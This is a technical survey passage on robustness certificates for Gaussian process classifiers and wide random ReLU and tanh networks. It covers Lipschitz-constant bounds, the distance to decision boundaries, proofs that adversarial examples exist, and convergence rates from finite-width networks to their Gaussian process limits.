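The 2018 theorem concerns a single draw from the posterior, but a Gaussian process classifier's label usually depends on class probabilities averaged over all draws. The theorem does not apply to these probabilities, because they come from a nonlinear function and are not Gaussian. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019) developed a separate certificate for them in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*.

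They approximate the posterior of the underlying score by a Gaussian and bound its mean and variance over T, with the same kind of linear bounds on the kernel. For two classes and the probit function, the average probability of the first class is

π(x) = Φ(μ̄(x) / √(1/λ² + v(x))),

where v(x) is the posterior variance and λ a fixed scale. A higher mean always raises π, while a higher variance moves it toward 1/2. Suppose λ = 1, the mean is between 0.5 and 1.2 throughout T and the variance is between 0.2 and 0.8. Then π is at least Φ(0.5/√1.8) ≈ 0.65 and at most Φ(1.2/√1.2) ≈ 0.86. Since it stays above 1/2, no input in T changes the label. In this two-class case, a bound on the mean would have been enough, because π is above 1/2 exactly when the mean is positive.

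In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021) extend the method to more kernels and to regression, where they certify the posterior mean. They prove that branch and bound gets within any chosen error of the true minimum and maximum in finitely many steps. Stopping it early still gives a valid bound. In the worst case, however, the running time is exponential in the number of inputs and, with more than two classes, also in the number of classes.

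Blaas and colleagues call their guarantees stronger than the 2018 bound because they are not probabilistic. They are stronger in that sense, but they apply to the mean of the process rather than to random draws from it. The linear process has a mean of zero everywhere, so a certificate for the mean correctly gives an output change of zero over any region. Yet with d = 2 and D = 0.1, one draw in a hundred changes by more than 0.198.

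Patanè and colleagues ran only small experiments, on spam detection with 11 features and on images of digits and clothing reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. In the images, they let only the pixels selected by SIFT vary, ten in the examples they show. Even so, for one digit and one point in a synthetic dataset, branch and bound found inputs that changed the label after a gradient-based attack had found none.

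They also compared two standard ways of approximating the posterior, the Laplace method and expectation propagation. On the digits and the synthetic data, the range of class probabilities over T was about a fifth as wide with expectation propagation, which is usually more accurate. Each set of bounds is valid only for the approximation it was computed from, so a certificate for an approximate posterior can differ greatly from one for the exact posterior, even when the bounds have almost no error.

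## Bounds for networks with random weights

A wide network with random weights is a good test of the Gaussian process approach because it needs no training data and the exact answer is sometimes known. De Palma and colleagues bound the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label when the layers are infinitely wide. Other researchers have bounded the Lipschitz constants of random networks with layers of finite width, and a third group has proved that random networks have adversarial examples very close to almost every input. These results largely agree once the output and its gradient are measured on the same scale, although they seem to contradict each other at first.

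### The distance to the decision boundary at infinite width

Suppose the network has a single output whose sign is the predicted label. The label can then change only where the output passes through zero. The first theorem of De Palma and colleagues applies to any Gaussian process with mean zero that satisfies two conditions, where |x| is the Euclidean length of x:

- The standard deviation of the output at x is at least C·|x|.
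- The kernel distance between x and y is at most M·C·|x − y|.

The constant C sets the scale of the output and doesn't affect the result, since multiplying the output by a positive number doesn't move its zeros. M measures how quickly the process varies relative to its size.

The region T is an ℓ1 ball, which contains every input whose changes add up to at most r in absolute value. With probability at least 1 − p, the label is the same throughout this ball if

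r ≤ p · |x*| · √π / (M · (12√(ln 4d) + 8 ln d · √(ln 2d) + 2√π)).

For a single direction, fixed before anyone draws the weights, the label stays the same out to a Euclidean distance of

r = π · p · |x*| / (2M + π).

The second theorem shows that infinitely wide random networks satisfy both conditions. For a fully connected ReLU network, M = 1 at any depth. A ReLU layer multiplies the variance at every input by the same factor, and squared kernel distances by at most that factor. Random biases increase the variance without changing the kernel distance in their own layer, so the bound still holds. In a convolutional network, M is the square root of the ratio of the number of pixels in the input to the number in the last layer before the network flattens its feature maps. Shrinking a 28-by-28 image to 7 by 7 gives M = 4, which divides the certified ℓ1 radius by four.

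If every input value has size about 1, then |x*| is about √d, so the certified ℓ1 radius grows like √d, up to logarithmic factors. The input's ℓ1 length is about d, so an adversary must change the input by at least a fraction of order 1/√d of that length. The same fraction applies to Euclidean distance and to the largest change in any one value, again up to logarithmic factors.

### Why the radius is proportional to the failure probability

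The proof first conditions on the output at x* having some value f₀. This splits the process into a mean, which stays close to f₀ near x*, and a random fluctuation, which is zero at x*. The label changes only if the fluctuation cancels the mean somewhere in the ball. Dudley's entropy integral and the Borell-TIS inequality together bound the largest fluctuation.

The last step averages over f₀, which is Gaussian. If the largest fluctuation is typically 0.1 and f₀ has standard deviation 1, the label can change mainly when f₀ lies between about −0.1 and 0.1, which happens in roughly 8% of draws. Halving the radius halves the fluctuation and so roughly halves this probability.

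Reducing the failure probability from 10% to 1% therefore makes the certified radius here ten times smaller, because some draws of the weights place x* almost exactly on the decision boundary, and no proof can exclude those draws. In the 2018 theorem of Cardelli and colleagues, the same reduction adds relatively little to the bound on the output change.

For a fixed direction, De Palma and colleagues instead use Rice's formula, which gives the expected number of zeros of a Gaussian process along a line. The probability of at least one zero is at most this expected number.

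### How much larger the true radius can be

For a fully connected network with d = 784 inputs, each equal to 1, |x*| = 28. If we allow a failure probability of 10%, the certified ℓ1 radius is about 0.027, and the certified distance along one fixed direction is about 1.71.

This input has an ℓ1 length of 784, and the certified change is 0.0035% of that. 1/√d is 3.6%, about a thousand times larger. The failure probability accounts for a factor of ten in this gap, and constants and logarithms account for the rest. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are not sharp.

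The linear process g·x from the previous section shows how much this matters. It satisfies both conditions with C = M = 1, and its exact radii are easy to compute. The output at x* is 28 times a standard Gaussian, and a change of a given ℓ1 size moves it most when applied entirely to the input with the largest absolute weight. The largest absolute value among the 784 weights averages about 3.4, so in 10% of draws a total change of about 1.0 is enough to change the label.

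| Region, at 10% failure probability | Theorem | Same proof, sharper steps | Exact value for the linear process |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball, radius | 0.027 | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| Euclidean ball, radius | 0.00097 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Box, half-width | 0.000035 | 0.0053 | 0.0056 |
| One fixed direction, distance | 1.71 | 3.8 | 8.7 or more |

The theorem's values for the Euclidean ball and the box come from fitting each inside the ℓ1 ball, as De Palma and colleagues do. This conversion is loose because a small ℓ1 ball contains only a very small box.

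The bounds in the third column use the comparison theorem from the previous section instead of the entropy integral, and they treat each region directly instead of fitting it inside an ℓ1 ball. The bound for the fixed direction also comes from solving the last inequality of the proof without rounding. The values hold for any infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU network with random weights, since M = 1 for all such networks. For the box, these changes make the certified half-width about 150 times larger, within 6% of the exact value for the linear process. Almost all the looseness therefore comes from how the original proof bounds the expected supremum and converts between norms.

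### Experiments on random and trained networks

De Palma and colleagues tested the predicted scaling by attacking random networks. Their main experiment used a small residual network with three blocks and color images with random pixel values. For each image size, they drew 200 networks and attacked each at ten random inputs with several methods, keeping the closest adversarial example.

The median ℓ1 distance grew like √d, the median Euclidean distance stayed roughly constant, and the median largest change in a single value shrank like 1/√d. The results matched the predicted scaling well from about 100 input values upward, and three other architectures gave similar results. An attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, so these experiments support the predicted scaling but don't validate the certified radius.

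They then trained 250 similar networks on two-class problems. On MNIST, the networks had to tell odd digits from even ones, and they reached 99.4% accuracy on test images. On CIFAR-10, they had to separate two arbitrary groups of five classes, one including airplanes and birds and the other including automobiles and cats. They reached 82.5% accuracy on test images and 98.8% on training images.

Training did not change the order of magnitude of the adversarial distance on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. On MNIST images, the median distance was close to that of an untrained network, although it fell for images of random pixels. On CIFAR-10, training reduced the median distance by a factor of about three. De Palma and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 networks may have relied on noise-like patterns, which would fit the large gap between training and test accuracy.

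The theory also predicts that the share of inputs with an adversarial example within a given distance rises in proportion to that distance. The prediction held for random images except at the largest distances. For real images it also failed at the smallest distances, because trained networks are usually confident about them and few lie very close to a boundary.

These experiments date from 2021 and used small networks on easy tasks, so they are weak evidence about today's image classifiers, which are much larger and trained very differently. A guarantee for trained networks would also need assumptions about the data. If the training set contains two nearly identical images with different labels and the network fits both, a decision boundary must lie between them.

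### A guarantee for a posterior, averaged over labels

De Palma and colleagues prove one extension to networks that have learned from data. Suppose a random network f generates the labels of the training inputs, and the user then draws a second network g from the posterior given those labels. Averaged over all the labels f could have produced, g has the same distribution as a network drawn from the prior, so the guarantee for random networks applies to g unchanged.

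The argument requires almost no calculation, but its guarantee holds only on average over training sets. For example, suppose the inputs near x* get mixed labels in 5% of cases and uniform labels in the other 95%. The posterior could then be fragile near x* in all of the 5% and still satisfy a guarantee with a failure probability of 10%. A user has one training set and can't tell from the theorem which case it belongs to. The argument also equates the two distributions by assuming that labels come from a random network, which isn't true of real labels.

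### Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU networks

The results so far assume infinitely wide layers. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant at finite width. The network has L hidden layers of m units each and no biases. The hidden weights have variance 2/m and the output weights have variance 1. With this scaling, each hidden layer preserves the average squared length of its input.

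In the October 2026 revision, they prove that the Euclidean Lipschitz constant over the whole input space is, with high probability, between

c · √(d · ln(eL)) and C · √(d · ln(eL)),

where c and C are fixed numbers that do not depend on the network. Depth has very little effect. Going from one hidden layer to 100 multiplies the expression by only about 2.4.

Earlier bounds were far looser for deep networks. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) gave an upper bound containing the factor (3√2)^L, which is about 1.9 million for ten hidden layers. Its lower bound was √d/4, so the gap between the two grew exponentially with depth. For networks with one hidden layer, both bounds were already of order √d.

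The exponential factor comes from multiplying the norms of the layers. A random m-by-m matrix with this variance has a norm of about 2.8, but it stretches a typical vector by only √2. The ReLUs then set about half the values to zero, which on average cancels the stretching.

### The entropy argument at finite width

Dirksen and colleagues apply the entropy integral to slopes instead of outputs. They first fix the hidden weights and leave only the output weights random. At an input x, the slope of the network in a direction z is then

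w · v(x, z),

where w is the vector of output weights and v(x, z) contains the slopes of the last hidden layer's units. Since w is Gaussian, the slopes for all x and z together form a Gaussian process, even though m is finite. The kernel distance between two slopes is the Euclidean distance between their vectors v. The largest slope is the Lipschitz constant, so what remains is to count the balls that cover all possible vectors v.

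Without biases, multiplying x by a positive number doesn't switch any unit on or off, so we can consider only inputs of length one. Each unit in the first layer switches at a hyperplane through the origin. If two inputs are close, few of these random hyperplanes separate them, so few units are in different states. The first layer's outputs are then also close, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

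These differences accumulate over L layers. To keep the change in v below γ, it is enough to place a grid on the sphere of inputs with a spacing of about γ²/L², up to logarithmic factors. The logarithm of the number of grid points is then of order d · ln(L/γ). Integrating its square root over γ gives √(d · ln(eL)), which is where the factor for depth comes from. (For extremely small γ, they instead count the possible on/off patterns of the units.)

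Because the lower bound matches, a better proof could not remove this factor. Dirksen and colleagues prove the lower bound by taking finite differences of the network in a fixed direction and showing that many of them are far enough apart for their maximum to be large. They disclose that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggested this approach and drafted the proof, which they then checked and rewrote.

The main obstacle to using the result is the width condition. The upper bound requires

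m ≥ C · d · L⁴ · ln²(eL),

and the lower bound requires m ≥ C · d · L⁶ · ln(eL). With 784 inputs and C = 1, the condition for the upper bound is about 280,000 units per layer for three hidden layers and 86 million for ten. The theorem gives no values for its constants, so it can't produce a numerical certificate even for a network that wide. It is still informative about what to expect, because it shows that the exponential growth in the earlier bounds comes from the method and not from the networks.

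### When a global constant is good enough

At a fixed input, the gradient of the same network has length of order √d, which requires only that m is at least of order L² · ln(eL). The largest gradient over the entire input space is longer only by a factor of order √(ln(eL)), so in the Euclidean norm a global Lipschitz constant is almost as good as a local one for these random networks. The same holds for a box, where the bound at a fixed input and the global constant are both of order d, apart from the same depth factor.

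For an ℓ1 ball, the relevant slope is the largest single entry of the gradient, and a global constant can be much larger than the slope at a fixed input. At a fixed input, this entry is only of order √(ln d) because the gradient is spread over all d coordinates. But at some input, one entry accounts for most of the gradient's length, so the global constant is of order √(d · ln(eL)).

This affects the radius within which the label is certified not to change. The output at an input with entries of size 1 is typically of order √d, so dividing it by the global constant gives a certified ℓ1 radius of order 1, ignoring the factor that depends on depth. De Palma and colleagues prove a radius of order √d, up to logarithmic factors. Their result is stronger because it considers only inputs near x*, but it requires infinite width.

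### Biases and smooth activations

With biases, the upper and lower bounds of Dirksen and colleagues no longer match. The lower bound stays the same whatever the biases are, because adding biases can't reduce the global Lipschitz constant. Far from the origin, biases become negligible compared with the inputs to each unit, so the network behaves like its bias-free version.

The upper bound becomes of order

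√d · (√L + √(ln m))

for common choices such as Gaussian biases with a fixed variance. The proof now has to treat inputs near the origin separately, and the ball that contains them has a radius that grows like 3^L. Covering it takes a number of points whose logarithm grows in proportion to L, and the square root of that gives the factor √L. The true constant is somewhere between the two bounds, so it might still grow as slowly as it does without biases.

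*High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube*, by Dick, Feischl and Zehetgruber, covers networks that use the smooth activation tanh instead of ReLU. For at least two hidden layers and any fixed biases, they prove that with high probability the Lipschitz constant over the unit cube is at most of order √d, a bound that does not grow with depth. On the same event, they bound all mixed derivatives with respect to different inputs, which are useful in numerical integration.

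Their proof follows how each layer changes the direction in which the input moves. A fresh random layer stretches a direction chosen beforehand by a factor close to 1. By covering all the relevant directions with a finite set, Dick and colleagues show that the factor is at most about 1 + 1/L for all of them simultaneously. Over L layers these factors multiply to at most about e, or 2.7. The required width is of order

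L³ · d² · (1 + ln d) + L² · (1 + ln(L/p)),

where p is the failure probability. With 784 inputs and two hidden layers, this is about 38 million units per layer before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

The bound may also be very loose. Dick and colleagues use Xavier initialization, which gives the output weights a variance of about 2/m. At any fixed input, the gradient then typically has a length of at most about 2√(d/m). For d = 100 and m = 1,000,000, this is 0.02, while their bound is of order 10. Some of this difference could arise because the bound covers every input in the cube, and the largest gradient there may be longer than the gradient at a fixed input. However, if the output weights affect the largest gradient as they do in the ReLU theorem, the bound is too large by a factor of roughly √m.

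Dirksen and colleagues also describe a 2026 conference paper by Evangelidis and Krahmer, which covers smooth activations in general. Its bound doesn't depend on the width but grows exponentially with depth, and it extends to networks after lazy training.

### Adversarial examples in the same networks

Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that in networks with random weights, most inputs x* have an adversarial example at a Euclidean distance of order |x*|/√d. The attack follows the gradient toward the opposite label. Their proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before, unlike in most networks in use.

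Later proofs removed this restriction. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, allow any constant depth and a wide range of widths, as long as the widths are polynomially related. They show that random ReLU networks are fragile because they are very close to linear near a typical input. The linear approximation given by the gradient at x* therefore stays accurate far enough from x* to reach the decision boundary.

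*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) covers a broad class of activations and, according to Geuchen and colleagues, needs no restriction on the width. The proof shows that, with high probability, the output at the original input is below some limit and a short step along the gradient changes the output by more than that limit, so the sign must flip.

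### How both results can be true

The guarantee gives a lower limit on the relative distance and the attacks give an upper limit, both of order 1/√d. The reason is easy to see in the scaling of Dirksen and colleagues.

Let every input value have size 1, so that |x*| = √d. The hidden layers roughly preserve this length, and the output weights have variance 1, so the output at x* is Gaussian with standard deviation about √d. The gradient at x* also has length about √d. If the network is nearly linear, a step of Euclidean length t against the gradient reduces the output by about t · √d, so a step of length about 1 can bring a typical output to zero.

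The Lipschitz constant is at most of order √(d · ln(eL)), so the output usually can't reach zero within a distance of order 1/√(ln(eL)). For a network of moderate depth, the upper and lower limits on the distance to a zero output are therefore both of order 1.

With 784 inputs, for example, the standard deviation of the output and the length of the gradient are both about 28. If the output is 20, the nearest change of label is about 20/28, or 0.71, away, but if the output is 2, it is only about 0.07 away. This is why the certified radius has to shrink in proportion to the failure probability.

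Whether a Lipschitz constant is of order √d or of order 1 depends only on how the weights are scaled, so the order alone is not evidence of fragility or robustness. Standard He initialization sets the variance of each weight to 2 divided by the number of values that enter its layer. Geuchen and colleagues point out that this divides their Lipschitz bounds by √d. It also divides the output by √d, up to a constant, so the distance to the boundary stays the same.

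| Order of magnitude for inputs of size 1 | Scaling of Dirksen and colleagues | Standard He initialization |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x* | √d | 1 |
| Length of the gradient at x* | √d | 1 |
| Euclidean Lipschitz constant | √(d · ln(eL)) | √(ln(eL)) |
| Euclidean distance to the nearest change of label | 1 | 1 |

The same scales explain why moving an input in a fixed direction changes the output much less than the worst move of the same length. A gradient of length √d spread evenly over d inputs has entries of size about 1. A direction chosen without knowledge of the weights is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the slope in that direction is also about 1. Changing the output by √d then requires moving a distance of order √d in that direction, which is comparable to the length of the input itself.

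Whether a distance of order 1 counts as robust depends on the size of the image. A change of Euclidean length 1, spread evenly over a 28-by-28 image, alters each pixel by about nine of the 255 brightness steps. In the ImageNet photographs discussed earlier, it alters each pixel by less than one step. The Euclidean distance from an input to a random network's decision boundary can therefore stay constant as images get larger, while the change per pixel that an adversary needs becomes too small to see.

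## Carrying the bound from infinite to finite width

Carrying a Gaussian process certificate over to a finite network requires a bound on the difference between the process and the network that holds over the whole region T at once. Many known theorems compare them only at a fixed list of inputs.

### Why agreement at a list of inputs is not enough

Let the inputs be the points of a circle with circumference 1, and let G be a Gaussian process on the circle that is constant, with a standard Gaussian value. Its output change is zero. Let f be G plus a spike of height 1 and width 1/m at a random place on the circle. Any given input lies under the spike with probability 1/m, so f and G agree at n inputs chosen in advance with probability at least 1 − n/m, which tends to 1 as m grows. But the output change of f over the circle is almost always 1, however large m is.

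Averaging over the region doesn't reveal the spike either, because the mean squared difference between f and G is at most 1/m. Balasubramanian, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) warn in *Gaussian Random Field Approximation via Stein's Method* that convergence in this averaged sense does not imply convergence of statistics such as the maximum. A certificate needs a bound on sup|f − G|, the largest difference anywhere in T, which is 1 in this example.

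### The Wasserstein distance

Since f and G are both random, the size of sup|f − G| depends on how we draw them together. Two standard Gaussian numbers typically differ by more than 1 if we draw them independently, but we can also use the same number for both, and then they don't differ at all. A coupling is any way of drawing f and G together that gives each of them its correct distribution. The Wasserstein distance in the supremum norm is the smallest root-mean-square difference that a coupling can achieve:

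W₂(f, G) = min √E[(sup|f − G|)²],

where the minimum runs over all couplings. A weaker version, W₁, uses the plain average of sup|f − G| and is never larger than W₂. More generally, W_p uses the p-th power. For a finite list of inputs, the Euclidean length of the vector of differences takes the place of the supremum.

### The transfer inequality

Draw f and G together from the best coupling. For every x in T,

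|f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ |f(x) − G(x)| + |G(x) − G(x*)| + |G(x*) − f(x*)|.

The first and last terms are each at most sup|f − G|, so the output change of f is at most that of G plus 2·sup|f − G|. If the output change of f exceeds δ, then either sup|f − G| exceeds t or the output change of G exceeds δ − 2t. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that sup|f − G| exceeds t is at most W₂²/t². Therefore

P(change of f > δ) ≤ P(change of G > δ − 2t) + W₂²/t².

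This holds for any t > 0, and any certificate for the Gaussian process can supply the first term on the right. In the linear example with two inputs and a box of side 0.1, the output change of G exceeds 0.198 in 1% of draws. If W₂ = 0.01 and t = 0.1, a finite network's output change exceeds 0.398 in at most 2% of draws. A smaller t gives a tighter bound on the output change but a higher failure probability. With t = 0.05, the bound is 0.298 and the failure probability is at most 5%.

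When only W₁ is available, the last term becomes W₁/t. This bound is weaker because halving the distance only halves the transfer's failure probability instead of dividing it by four.

The allowance of 2t does not shrink with T, so it can make up most of the certified bound when the region is very small. A bound on derivatives avoids this. Suppose no partial derivative of f − G exceeds D in absolute value anywhere in a box of half-width ε. Then f − G changes by at most ε·d·D between x* and any point of the box, and this amount can replace 2t.

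### Known rates of convergence

*Quantitative Gaussian Approximation of Randomly Initialized Deep Neural Networks* (Basteri and Trevisan, 2022) gave the first explicit convergence rates for deep networks at any finite list of inputs. *Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Weights* (Trevisan, 2023) improved the rate to 1/m under a non-degeneracy condition, which holds if the matrix of kernel values at the inputs is invertible. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) extended the original rate to many other architectures.

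Eldan, Mikulincer and Schramm (2021) instead compared whole functions, for networks with one hidden layer and inputs on a sphere. Balasubramanian and colleagues covered networks of any depth. Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a result for inputs in solid balls. In October 2026, Wiederhold and colleagues obtained a much faster convergence rate for networks with one hidden layer.

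| Result | Depth (hidden layers) | Inputs | Distance | Activation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basteri and Trevisan | any | finite list | W₂ | Lipschitz | m^(−1/2) |
| Trevisan | any | finite list, non-degenerate kernel | W_p | Lipschitz | m^(−1) |
| Agazzi and colleagues | general architectures | finite list | W_p | Lipschitz | m^(−1/2) |
| Favaro and colleagues | any | sphere | W₂, mean square | ReLU | m^(−1/8) |
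| Eldan, Mikulincer and Schramm | 1 | sphere | W₁ or W₂, supremum | polynomial | m^(−1/6) |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | any | sphere | W₁, supremum | Lipschitz | about m^(−1/(8d−2)) for one hidden layer |
| Favaro and colleagues | any | ball | W₂, supremum, with derivatives | smooth | m^(−1/8) |
| Wiederhold and colleagues | 1 | any compact set | W₂, supremum | polynomial | m^(−1/2) |

Only the last four rows support the transfer inequality. Wiederhold and colleagues list the distance in Eldan, Mikulincer and Schramm's result as W₁, while Balasubramanian and colleagues describe it as W₂. A Lipschitz activation is one with bounded slope, such as ReLU or tanh. A compact set is one that is closed and bounded, which includes every box and ball in this reference.

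A sphere has no interior, so a bound on a sphere usually does not cover a box around x*. ReLU networks without biases are an exception, because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output of both the network and its limit by the same number. A bound on the unit sphere therefore extends to every input, so the result of Balasubramanian and colleagues covers regions for these networks, though only at a very slow rate when d is large.

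Most of these results assume Gaussian weights. Balasubramanian and colleagues also allow other distributions with suitable moments, as does *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), by Balasubramanian and Ross. Wiederhold and colleagues list Balasubramanian and Ross's rate as m^(−1/6) for one hidden layer, in W₁ and at a finite set of inputs.

Favaro and colleagues also prove that, even at a single input, the distance between the network's output and a Gaussian with the same variance is at least of order 1/m. A bound in the supremum norm covers every input, so it can't shrink faster than 1/m.

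### How the 2026 proof handles infinitely many inputs

Wiederhold and colleagues start from Basteri and Trevisan's bound for a finite list of inputs. Fixing the hidden weights, as in the proof of Dirksen and colleagues, makes the outputs at n inputs exactly Gaussian at any width. Their covariance matrix is an average over the m hidden units, so it typically differs from the limiting kernel matrix K by an amount of order 1/√m.

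To couple the network with its limit, one draws a single vector of n standard Gaussians and multiplies it by the square root of each covariance matrix. The distance is then at most

(1/√m) · F/√λ,

where F measures how much one unit's contribution to the covariance matrix fluctuates, and λ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of K. The eigenvalue matters because square roots are very sensitive near zero. If a variance rises from 1 to 1.01, the standard deviation rises by only 0.005. If it rises from 0.0001 to 0.0101, the standard deviation rises by 0.09.

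Next they work out how this bound grows with the number of inputs, n. A covariance matrix has n² entries, so F can grow in proportion to n. The eigenvalues of K have a sum proportional to n, so λ can't grow faster than n. So in the best case, F/√λ grows like √n.

Polynomial activations achieve this best case. If the activation has degree r, the whole network is a polynomial of degree at most r in its d input coordinates, however wide it is. K therefore has at most as many positive eigenvalues as such a polynomial has coefficients. For a quadratic activation and 784 input coordinates, the limit is 308,505, however many inputs are on the list. As the inputs fill a box on an ever finer grid, each of these eigenvalues grows in proportion to n.

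The distance over all n inputs is then at most of order √(n/m). Dividing by √n gives a root-mean-square error per input of at most order 1/√m for any n. The grid can therefore be refined without limit at fixed width, which turns the bound at a list of inputs into a bound on the mean squared difference over the whole box.

This is still not enough for a certificate. In the spike example, the root-mean-square error per input is also at most 1/√m for any n, yet the supremum is 1. The last step rules out spikes because a polynomial of fixed degree can't be large in only a tiny part of a box. Its largest value on the box is at most (r + 1)^d times its root-mean-square value. This gives a bound of order m^(−1/2) in the supremum norm, with an explicit constant. The bound holds on any compact set, since every compact set fits in a box.

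Polynomials allow a shortcut that needs no grid. The values at a suitable finite list of inputs determine a polynomial of degree r, so a bound at this one list controls the entire region. For example, if the activation is the identity and there are no biases, the network is linear and its values at d inputs determine it. Trevisan's theorem applies to those d inputs, so the rate over the region is 1/m. For higher degrees, his theorem doesn't apply because the activation is no longer Lipschitz. Wiederhold and colleagues list a theorem by Celli and Peccati with the same rate for continuously differentiable activations. If its conditions allow polynomials, the shortcut would improve Wiederhold and colleagues' rate to 1/m for higher degrees too.

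### What the proof leaves out

The most important omission is ReLU. When a kernel matrix is invertible at every list of inputs, it has as many positive eigenvalues as inputs. The eigenvalues still add up to an amount proportional to n, so the smallest one can't grow with n, and the error per input no longer stays bounded as the grid becomes finer. ReLU networks can also have narrow spikes. Three units are enough to build one:

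(ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − w) + ReLU(x − 2w))/w

has height 1 and width 2w.

Wiederhold and colleagues sketch a possible extension. If the slope of f − G is bounded, a tall spike can't be arbitrarily narrow, so a small mean-square difference still limits the supremum. This limit is weak in high dimension, because a spike with a moderate slope takes up almost no volume. The bound on the supremum is proportional to the mean-square difference raised to the power 2/(d + 2). With d = 784 inputs, a mean-square rate of m^(−1/2) would become a supremum rate of m^(−1/786).

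The proof also covers only one hidden layer. In a deep network, Basteri and Trevisan's finite-list argument passes the error from layer to layer, which requires a Lipschitz activation, but the step that rules out spikes requires a polynomial activation. Only polynomials of degree one or less satisfy both conditions, and with those the network is linear apart from a constant.

Polynomial activations seriously restrict what a network with one hidden layer can compute. If the activation is quadratic, the network can compute only quadratic functions, however many units it has. The result is a useful theoretical advance, but it applies to few networks that anyone would deploy.

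### Deeper networks and other architectures

For deep networks with smooth activations such as tanh, Favaro and colleagues have the strongest result in the table. They also condition on the hidden layers to make the output Gaussian, but they compare covariances for entire functions rather than at a list of inputs. Their method does not need a lower bound on the eigenvalues, which probably explains part of the slower rate.

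Favaro and colleagues get from an averaged distance to the supremum by also bounding the averaged size of many derivatives. A function whose derivatives are all small on average can't have a tall, narrow spike. The number of derivatives needed grows with the input dimension, and with 784 inputs, controlling the values and first derivatives takes derivatives up to order 394. ReLU doesn't have a second derivative at zero, so they obtain only a mean-square bound for it. They don't calculate the constant for whole functions, which they describe as much more complicated than for a finite list of inputs.

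Balasubramanian and colleagues need fewer assumptions about the activation, but their bound for deep networks is informative only if each hidden layer is far wider than the next. With two inputs and a second hidden layer of 100 units, the first hidden layer would need far more than 10²² units. If the activation has three bounded derivatives, it would need fewer, but still far more than a million. They attribute this requirement to their method, since networks converge to a Gaussian process even when layer widths don't meet it.

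Agazzi and colleagues use Tensor Programs, a formal language that describes a network as a sequence of matrix multiplications and functions applied to each unit. Other proofs usually rely on each layer having independent weights, but a recurrent network uses the same matrix at every step. Tensor Programs record where a matrix is reused, and the limiting Gaussian process includes the resulting correlations.

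Their proof goes through the program line by line and uses the same Gaussian noise for the finite network and its limit. The resulting error is at most a constant times the sum of 1/√m over all hidden widths m. An extension of the language covers transformer-style attention layers. However, the theorem holds only for a fixed list of inputs, and its constant depends on that list in an unspecified way. Wiederhold and colleagues suggest that their method could extend such bounds to whole regions if that dependence were known.

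### How wide the network must be

Suppose the distance equals m raised to the stated power, with a constant of 1, and we allow t = 0.1 and a 1% chance that the transfer fails. The transfer inequality then requires W₂ to be at most 0.01, or W₁ to be at most 0.001 if only W₁ is available.

| Rate in the supremum norm | Distance | Required width |
|---|---|---|
| m^(−1), the fastest possible | W₂ | 10² |
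| m^(−1/2), one hidden layer, polynomial | W₂ | 10⁴ |
| m^(−1/8), any depth, smooth | W₂ | 10¹⁶ |
| m^(−1/14), Lipschitz, d = 2 | W₁ | 10⁴² |
| m^(−1/6270), Lipschitz, d = 784 | W₁ | 10¹⁸⁸¹⁰ |

A layer with 10⁴ units is realistic, but a first layer with 10¹⁶ units would have almost 8 × 10¹⁸ weights for a 784-pixel image. A slower rate also makes the required width more sensitive to t and to the failure probability. Halving t multiplies the width by 4 at rate m^(−1/2) and by 256 at rate m^(−1/8). Reducing the failure probability from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the width by 100 at the first rate and by 10⁸ at the second.

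The derivative bound of Favaro and colleagues can greatly reduce the required width for small regions with few inputs. With two inputs and a box of half-width 0.05, the same allowance of 0.2 is met if no partial derivative of f − G exceeds 2 in size. If the constant is again 1, a width of about 390,000 is enough, compared with 10¹⁶. With 784 inputs, the derivative bound is worse than the original one.

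The constant matters too. We can check it for the identity activation with two inputs, no biases and a box of side 0.1 around (1, 0). Let the hidden weights have variance 1 and the output weights variance 1/m. The network is then s·(g₁x₁ + g₂x₂), where g₁ and g₂ are standard Gaussians and s² is an average of m squared standard Gaussians. The limit is the same function with s = 1. If both use the same g₁ and g₂, the distance between them is at most about 0.77/√m, so a width of 5,900 is enough to bring it down to about 0.01.

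The explicit formula of Wiederhold and colleagues gives a constant of about 920 for the same box, even with the most favorable eigenvalue bound, and a required width of 8.5 billion. The constant is large because the inputs in a small box are nearly parallel, which makes the smallest eigenvalue tiny. Applying the theorem to a larger box that contains the region, with side 1.9, reduces the constant to about 134 and the required width to 180 million. That width is still about 30,000 times what the direct calculation requires.

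In high dimension, the factor (r + 1)^d is a bigger problem. For a quadratic activation and 784 inputs, it is 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, and the required width is proportional to its square. The factor is this large because the proof counts terms in which each input has degree up to r, even though the network's total degree is at most r. Counting only the terms that can occur reduces the factor to about 1,700. The rest of the constant still depends on the dimension through the smallest eigenvalue.

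### Conditioning on data

Everything so far concerns networks before training. The 2018 theorem of Cardelli and colleagues also covers a Gaussian process conditioned on data. But conditioning on unlikely data can turn a small difference between the finite network's prior and the Gaussian process prior into a large difference between their posteriors.

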